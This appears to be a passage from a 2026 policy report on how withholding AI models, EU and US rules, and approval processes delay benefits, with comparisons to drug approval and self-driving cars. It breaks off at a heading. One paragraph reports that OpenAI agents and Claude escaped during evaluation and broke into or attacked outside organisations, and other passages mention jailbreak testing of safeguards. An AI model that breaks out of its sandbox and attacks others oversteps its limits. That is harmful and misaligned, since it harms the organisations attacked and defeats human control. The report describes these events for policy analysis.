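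Competitors' closed models also limit the effects of withholding a model. OpenAI, for example, has its own cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber. If a competitor released a model as capable as the withheld one, with weak safeguards, withholding would no longer do much to stop attackers. Users would also lose less, since they could switch to the competitor's model. The cautious developer would then lose the most and have a strong reason to release its own model.

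### Was the hold marketing, and was it too short?

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws it found and that Anthropic withheld the details. Some online commenters also compared the announcement to OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2.

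Schneier is right that outsiders could not check most of the results. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but secrecy also makes exaggeration easier. His point about patches fits the open-source figures but not Mozilla's. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, and claims a lead mainly in finding the most sophisticated ones and in exploiting them. The UK's AI Security Institute offers some independent support for this, as Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. The hold was certainly good publicity, but the danger behind it seems to have been real. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the hold as necessary on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

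Other evidence suggests that Anthropic moved too fast. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. Anthropic had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release, which gave it a financial reason to have its best model on the market.

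The safeguards have nonetheless held up fairly well. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by 30 June, and Anthropic says that US government testers consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company accepted a commercial cost by blocking many harmless requests. Outside testing was the weakest part of the process, because Anthropic launched the model while the UK institute was still making progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since promised to give US government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. If they can start while the company is still running its own tests, they will have more time without delaying the release.

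## Laws and approval rules that postpone use

A developer that chooses to hold back a model can release it at any time, but when a law causes the delay, the developer must first satisfy a regulator or persuade legislators to change the law. Technology companies often blame European rules for late launches. The best-documented delays came from privacy and competition law, and most of the strict rules in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet.

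### Four ways a rule causes delay

A rule can ban the sale of a product until a regulator approves it, as with new drugs. Or it can let companies launch without approval but require tests and documents first. If the rule is unclear, a company may wait because it does not know what would be legal. A regulator can also order a product off the market, or a company can withdraw it to avoid breaking the law.

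| Cause of delay | How to measure it | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Time from application to decision | The company may not have been ready to launch anyway |
| Compliance work | Time to launch, compared with a similar product outside the rule | Staff may do the work while engineers finish the product |
| Legal uncertainty | Time to launch before and after a regulator publishes clear guidance | Other conditions may change at the same time |
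| Withdrawal | Days off the market, multiplied by the number of users | Users may switch to another product |

For AI, the easiest figure to find is the time between a product's American and European launches. This includes any time the company spent on translation or on finding enough compute. Companies also have a reason to blame the law for the gap, because doing so supports their case for weaker rules. So it helps to check what the law required.

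### The AI Act's moving dates

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict requirements on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most other uses face few or no new requirements.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the prohibited practices |
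| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The EU postponed the last two dates through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so without standards it has to work out for itself what compliance requires. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI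 Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep updating.

The Council, which represents the member states, gave the postponement its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law took effect on 27 July, only six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A company planning to launch a recruitment tool that August had to do compliance work it might not need yet, bet on a postponement, or delay the launch until the law was settled.

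The EU AI Act's later dates give companies less reason to hold back products, but they also postpone the Act's protections by 12 to 16 months. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, the rules will still delay products when they take effect in 2027 and 2028.

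Even then, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will not need a regulator's approval. They will have to check before launch that the system meets the requirements, but they can usually do this themselves. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices generally needs an outside assessment, which many of these products already require.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, quotes a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The estimate is little help in judging how long compliance delays a launch. If an employee costs €80,000 a year, the higher figure pays for about six months of one person's work. Six people could do that work in a month, and compliance would not delay the launch if they were done before the engineers finished building the system.

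### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models do not need permission to release them in the EU. Those with the most advanced models must tell the European Commission about them during development, and must assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, and require a developer to make it safer. In serious cases, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

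The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its enforcement powers only if those discussions fail. The Act is therefore more likely to delay a model through compliance work than through a formal ban. But a developer that expects a dispute may still launch later in Europe, or not launch there at all.

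The first big test of these powers concerns models that escaped while their developers were evaluating them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and might open formal investigations that month or in January. These inquiries have not taken any model off the European market.

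They may also fail on legal grounds. The EU AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents. The Commission's AI Office may be understaffed too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Under the current law, a staff shortage mostly weakens supervision, because companies can release models without waiting for the office. If the EU required prior approval, the same shortage would delay releases.

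### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived late in Europe or temporarily disappeared there:

| Product | Wait | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unavailable for about four weeks | An order from Italy's privacy regulator |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Almost four months after the American and British launch | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
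| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | Five months after the American launch | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Meta AI, 2024–25 | About nine months after Meta paused the launch | A request from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Unavailable for 19 days worldwide | American export controls |

The AI Act caused none of these delays. Its obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after the first four products had launched or returned.

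In Italy, the law clearly caused the interruption. The regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it after adding privacy information and an age check. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky first found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More Italians also started using tools that get around internet blocks. A later version of the study found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban. The effect on productivity is therefore uncertain, but it was short.

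Apple's explanation is only partly convincing. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let competitors' products work with the iPhone, and Apple said this might weaken its users' security. The law did not ban Apple Intelligence or require approval for it. It probably affected the decision, because Apple offered the features from the start on Macs in Europe, which were not subject to the same obligations. But Apple Intelligence did not support French, German, Italian or Spanish until the day it reached European iPhones, so most Europeans would have had to wait for their own language anyway.

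Meta blamed a regulator's request for the delay of its AI assistant in Europe, but the request did not prevent a launch. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta said that its assistant would be second-rate without this data, and paused the European release. In March 2025 it launched the assistant in Europe with a model it had not trained on European users' data, so it could probably have released a similar version sooner.

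Some delays to AI use in Europe are unrelated to European law. Few of the partners that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 were European. In late May, European Commission officials planned to ask Anthropic to make the model available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

### Testing before release in the United States

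American law does not require government approval for new AI models either. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

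Ten days later the government used export controls to effectively stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anyway. Anthropic said the government's letter arrived on a Friday evening and did not explain the security concern in detail (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

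To get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to report security risks and to agree release procedures with the government for current and future models. The Commerce Department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). So the government can already block a release in practice, but developers have no published test they can pass to avoid a block. This uncertainty may delay releases even if the government never uses the power again.

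Several proposals would replace this with formal rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory testing of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this plan's test would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If CAISI had too few testers, some models would be released without a full evaluation under the deadline, or would have to wait if there were no deadline. Congress could avoid both problems by giving CAISI enough staff and computing power before making the tests mandatory, which OpenAI also recommends.

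Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block dangerous releases. Outside testers would check for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's chief executive compares this to the inspections that aircraft must pass. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to protect its own position. This concern is reasonable because a large developer can afford tests that might delay a smaller competitor by months.

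The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would require developers to publish a risk report no later than the day they release a frontier model. The largest developers would also need continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the government could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days to stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. The developer could challenge either order in a hearing, where the government would have to justify it.

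A separate Senate bill would create a mandatory testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

| Rule or proposal | Testing before release | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House order, in force | Voluntary | None in the order itself |
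| OpenAI's plan | Mandatory, with a deadline | None |
| Anthropic's plan | Mandatory | A government agency could block or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk report due by release, plus continuing assessments of the largest developers | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risks |

Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first, though members can introduce them again.

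A mandatory 30-day test would not have delayed GPT-4 if it had run during the seven months OpenAI spent preparing the model. If the test had started only once the model was ready, the public would have got it a month later. The next model would probably face the same wait, so users would stay about a month behind where they would otherwise be.

### What late and unsafe drug approvals cost

The evidence about prior approval is much better for medicines, where economists have studied it for over 50 years. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective, in addition to proving that they were safe. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He used earlier trends in drug sales to predict how many would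 have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the fall to it. He estimated that the law harmed patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on drugs would have, even after counting the benefit of avoiding ineffective drugs. But the number of new drugs was falling in other countries too, so his comparison may exaggerate the law's effect.

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that delays at the FDA led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He estimated that the agency's extra caution, compared with regulators abroad, prevented only about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in a bad case. The range for delay is wide because the estimate depends heavily on which late drugs he counted and how many people they would have saved. The libertarian Cato Institute published the study, but its conclusion is not unusual among economists.

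The best evidence comes from a law that made approval faster. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to decide within set times. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used drug sales to estimate the value of getting drugs sooner, then converted that value into years of life. Faster approval was worth 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 life-years, which the researchers treated as an upper limit on the harm. The estimated benefit was therefore at least two and a half times the harm, although the researchers inferred it from sales, not from patients' health.

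The FDA's drug-review deadlines may still have made some decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the paper's data. If the effect is real, it supports hiring more reviewers instead of just making the existing ones work faster.

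The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one. Regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. They found that the best figure was 24 to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment. The best figure for prostate cancer was 1.2 to 1.5%, so the normal standard was too lenient for that disease.

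The need for different standards also applies to AI. A tool that helps doctors treat a fatal disease may deserve approval on weaker evidence than one that writes advertisements, even if both use the same model. The drug studies' estimates of lives lost do not apply to AI, partly because drug trials take years, while the proposed tests of AI models might take weeks. A misused AI model can also harm people who never used it, and nobody can recall published weights, whereas a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it and regulators can withdraw it. The drug studies also measure harm from past mistakes, so they cannot show how much harm would come from a catastrophe that has never happened.

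### Self-driving cars

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined how safe self-driving cars should be before people can use them. It compared allowing the cars in 2020, when they would be 10% safer than the average human driver, with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios with different rates of adoption and improvement, the early launch saved more lives in nearly all cases over the first 15 years and in every case over the longer term. The difference was often hundreds of thousands of lives.

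The main reason is that cars can improve while people use them. The result depends on early crashes not turning the public against the technology, and on the cars being ready in 2020. In reality, engineering held them back more than approval rules did. Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but only in a small area.

The cars that arrived later are much more than 10% safer, at least where Waymo operates. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. This is strong evidence that the cars reduce injuries, but there is too little data to reliably compare deaths, since human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance at the average American rate. Cars that are safer on average can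 also still fail in particular situations. Officials in Austin, Texas, found that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software to fix this.

Permits still limit where the cars can operate. In August 2025 New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars, but only with a trained person behind the wheel. If Waymo's figures also held in New York, a ban on driverless service would allow some injuries that the cars would have prevented. The number would be small in the first years, because a new service covers only a tiny share of a city's traffic.

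In California in October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits, giving as one reason that the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise responded by stopping driverless service across the country, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxi business a year later. The suspension did not stop the technology, as Waymo, a competitor, continued to expand.

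AI developers can also learn from early use, which is a reason to prefer a limited release to a long wait. But crash statistics are a useful guide to the safety of self-driving cars because accidents are frequent and mostly small. Regulators can stop a fleet after one serious crash, whereas the first serious failure of a very capable AI system might be too large to learn from.

### Privacy law and products that never launched

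The GDPR, the EU privacy law behind several of the European delays, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce the value users get from apps by about a third.

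Some of that fall may have other causes. The app store is global, so the study had no comparison group of apps that the law could not affect, and Google was changing its own rules during the same period. The estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some apps that never launched might have become popular.

The main lesson for AI is that a new rule may lead small companies that build products on other companies' models to give up, whereas OpenAI can pay lawyers to deal with it. Users then lose more than they would from a delay because they never get the product, and counting only late launches would miss this loss.

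### Can rules speed up adoption?

Supporters of regulation reply that people use new technology sooner when they trust it. The European Commission's *AI Act* says its measures will strengthen uptake and investment as well as safety, but gives no evidence that they have done so.

Restaurant hygiene grades provide better evidence. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display them in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants with an A grade earned about 6% more than before, while those with a C earned slightly less. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Customers responded to the grades because they could not easily check hygiene themselves, and many AI products are also hard for customers to assess.

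Clear rules can also make approval faster. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type took 34% longer to approve in the US than later ones, a difference of about seven months. The novelty of the technology explained little of this difference, but approval became much faster once the FDA published guidelines. This suggests that the missing European standards could delay AI products more than the requirements themselves.

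The argument that rules can speed up adoption by building trust is strongest for buyers such as hospitals, which cannot easily test an AI system and may be liable if it harms a patient. An independent check could persuade them to buy one sooner. The argument is much weaker for programmers who already use AI every day, because distrust is not holding them back.

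## Which benefits wait for better AI

Delaying an AI model delays a benefit only if people are waiting for that model. Mathematicians often are waiting for a better model, but a patient is more likely to be waiting for a clinical trial to finish, and a company for its own staff to change how they work.

### Discoveries from unreleased models

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, as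 Radar Digital (2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...*

Any mathematician can now build on these results without access to the models, so a developer that withholds a model for safety reasons can still share its discoveries. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes a more practical example. Some people suspected that unexplained numbers in American encryption standards concealed a backdoor. An internal Claude model took less than half an hour to trace them to an ordinary random number generator, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Everyone who relies on the standards benefits from knowing this.

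Mathematical results can also be checked unusually quickly. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because checking is so fast, the main constraints are the model's ability and the compute to run it. A compute shortage would therefore postpone such results by about as much as it postpones better models.

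A release delay still matters to mathematicians outside the company, because the developer's staff choose which problems the internal model works on. By July Anthropic's Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. People with access to a model like this can try it on the problems they are stuck on.

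Practical uses of a theorem may take longer. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Computers multiply matrices constantly, but a method that is faster on enormous matrices can be slower on the sizes engineers use.

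### One drug's path to patients

A new drug takes longer to check than a mathematical proof, because people have to take it and doctors have to wait for the effects. Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to pick the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule.

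In the table, the company's schedule comes from *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the dates of earlier steps from *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, and the start date of the final trial from the *AI drug pipeline tracker* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Everything after September 2026 is a plan.

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target and design the molecule | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | About 18 months |
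| Run early trials and prepare the final one | Mid-2021 to September 2026 | About 5 years |
| Recruit about 320 patients for the final trial | To November 2028 | 26 months |
| Treat the last patient for a year and analyse the results | To December 2029 | 13 months |
| Prepare the application for approval | To March 2030 | 3 months |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | To September 2030 | 6 months |

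The whole path takes almost 11 years. AI mainly shortened the first step, which typically takes four to five years. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that the company has finished this step in as little as nine months with some drugs, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Recruiting patients for the final trial will take longer than designing the drug did. Even if everything goes to plan, about half or more of the people diagnosed when that trial began will have died before approval.

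The company can't skip the final trial. In the previous one, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 using physics simulation and machine learning, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". If it reaches patients in 2027, it will have been found with the AI of 2020,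 so nothing that happens to datacentres or frontier models this year can delay it.

### What AI has shortened so far

Human trials normally have three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients, and takes up to two years. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. The full process usually takes longer than this, partly because companies lose time between trials. IntuitionLabs cites a study of 405 drugs approved between 2010 and 2020, in which the median time in clinical development was 8.3 years. Regulatory review is short by comparison. The FDA aims to review priority drugs in 6 months and others in 10.

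AI has not yet made drug development faster overall. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that total development time in 2025 was as long as at any point in the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow recruitment, and the gaps between them grew.

In the latest three-year period, 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase I, a much higher share than for similar companies' other drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a rate of 80 to 90% for companies built around AI. But in both sources, AI-enabled drugs did about as well as others in Phase II. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI can help design molecules with these properties. Success in Phase II depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which AI has not yet been shown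 to predict.

Even the Phase I advantage is based on small samples and may come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

If the advantage is real, it leads to more drugs but not to faster trials. IntuitionLabs puts the usual pass rates at 47% in Phase I, 28% in Phase II and 55% in Phase III, so about 7% of drugs that start trials get through all three. Raising the Phase I rate to 75% without changing the others would bring this to almost 12%, giving companies about 60% more successful drugs from the same number of candidates.

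### Could better AI make trials faster?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speculated in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. She points out in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that however good the drug is, a company still has to recruit patients and side effects still take time to appear.

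Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is her best example. Rats' responses to osteoporosis drugs predict human responses unusually well, and almost 84% of Phase III trials of these drugs succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two are in late-stage development, which suggests that better prediction is not enough to make companies pursue them. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so proving that a drug prevents them takes 10,000 to 16,000 participants, three to five years and up to $1 billion.

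Trials can finish sooner if the regulator accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, trials could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. AI can help find such measurements, but getting bone density accepted took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process. She also argues that AI needs much more data from early human trials before it can predict which drugs will work, so slow trials also hold back the AI.

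Amodei shares part of this worry. In his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says he expects AI to speed up drug discovery so much that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up", and he wants regulators to prepare.

Some companies are trying to use AI on the trials themselves. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes one, Formation Bio. AI can already draft regulatory documents and help match patients to trials. The FDA has announced a pilot programme to assess AI in early trials, according to Swissinfo.

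A simpler change that doesn't need AI could save more time. RSM's *Life sciences industry outlook* reports that the FDA plans to ask for one large final trial by default instead of two. Generate Biomedicines is running two Phase III trials of an asthma drug, with 786 people in each. Running only one would halve the number of patients to recruit.

### How much of a six-month delay reaches patients

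Even if a drug's trials take eight years, a six-month delay to an AI model can make patients wait longer, because the trials can't start until researchers have designed the drug.

Researchers don't have to stop work while they wait for a better model, though. Suppose a new model can design a drug in nine months and the current one needs 18. If the new model is six months late, researchers can use the current one for those six months and finish a third of the work. The new model then does the rest in six months. They finish after 12 months instead of nine, so the six-month delay costs the drug three months. More generally, if the new model is k times as fast and arrives d months late:

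**delay to the drug = d × (1 − 1/k)**

This assumes that researchers can switch models partway and that the current model would need longer than d to finish. If the current model can't do the work at all, k is effectively infinite and the drug is delayed by the full six months.

| Situation when the model arrives six months late | Delay to patients |
|---|---|
| The drug is in trials, and new AI would not speed them up | None |
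| The drug is in trials, and new AI would make current recruitment 25% faster | About 5 weeks |
| Design is starting, and new AI would be twice as fast | 3 months |
| Current AI could not find the drug at all | 6 months |
| The finished design would have waited six months for a trial anyway | None |

For most drugs, the delay is therefore probably three months or less. If trials keep their present length, drugs designed with next year's models will reach patients in the late 2030s, so most of the loss would occur then. The loss could still be large, since a three-month delay to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year leads to 2,500 deaths. The estimate would rise if better AI could find many drugs that current models can't, and fall if Amodei's jam appears, because extra candidates would only lengthen the queue for trials.

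### Adoption is much wider than profit

Surveys of AI use at work give very different results. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the bureau's national figure, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks the results down by company size. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) looks at which businesses pay for AI. The polling company Gallup asks employees (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two other surveys mostly ask managers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covered nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey.

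| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early autumn 2026 | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | The same, for businesses with at least 250 staff | 40.7% |
| St. Louis Fed, September 2026 | US businesses that paid for AI | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms using AI in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
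| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Organisations that regularly use AI for at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |

The Census figure is low partly because most businesses are small and each one counts equally. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Depth of use matters more than any of these totals. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In Britain, the share of businesses using AI has almost tripled since late 2023, but ONS, the national statistics office, finds that the average number of AI technologies per user rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6.

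So far, most companies don't see AI's effect in their accounts. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% credited it with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no effect on productivity over the past three years, although on average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three.

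Individual workers are much more positive. Eighty per cent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive. Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations with AI reported a positive effect on productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organisation works. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that the gains are mostly in individual tasks.

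People can also misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers felt faster with AI but were about 20% less productive. The models used in that trial are now very old. In early 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. METR's October assessment of the company implies a much larger effect since then. But Anthropic builds the models and employs people who know how to use them, so its gains are a poor guide to those at an insurance company or a hospital.

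Job losses, one of the harms that a delay might postpone, have also been small so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of firms in a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 saw no effect from AI on total employment, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. The answers were similar for small and large firms. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped reduce their workforce, though 32% had expected this a year earlier.

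### What companies are waiting for

McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan thinks "the organization's ability to absorb change" increasingly limits the gains from AI. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This may exaggerate the benefit of redesign, because companies that already profit from AI have more reason to reorganise around it. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that the barriers businesses cited most often were the lack of an obvious need for AI and a shortage of skills. A better model might create a need, but the skills shortage would take longer to fix.

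One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. These costs include the fees that developers charge for each piece of text a model reads or writes. The share was highest among technology and financial companies, at about a quarter. If datacentre delays make compute more expensive, these companies will have to cut back first, including some that have learned to use AI well.

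The survey closed on 8 June, the day before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the flat profit figure doesn't reflect what companies have done with the much stronger models that followed.

### Three trials of AI tutors

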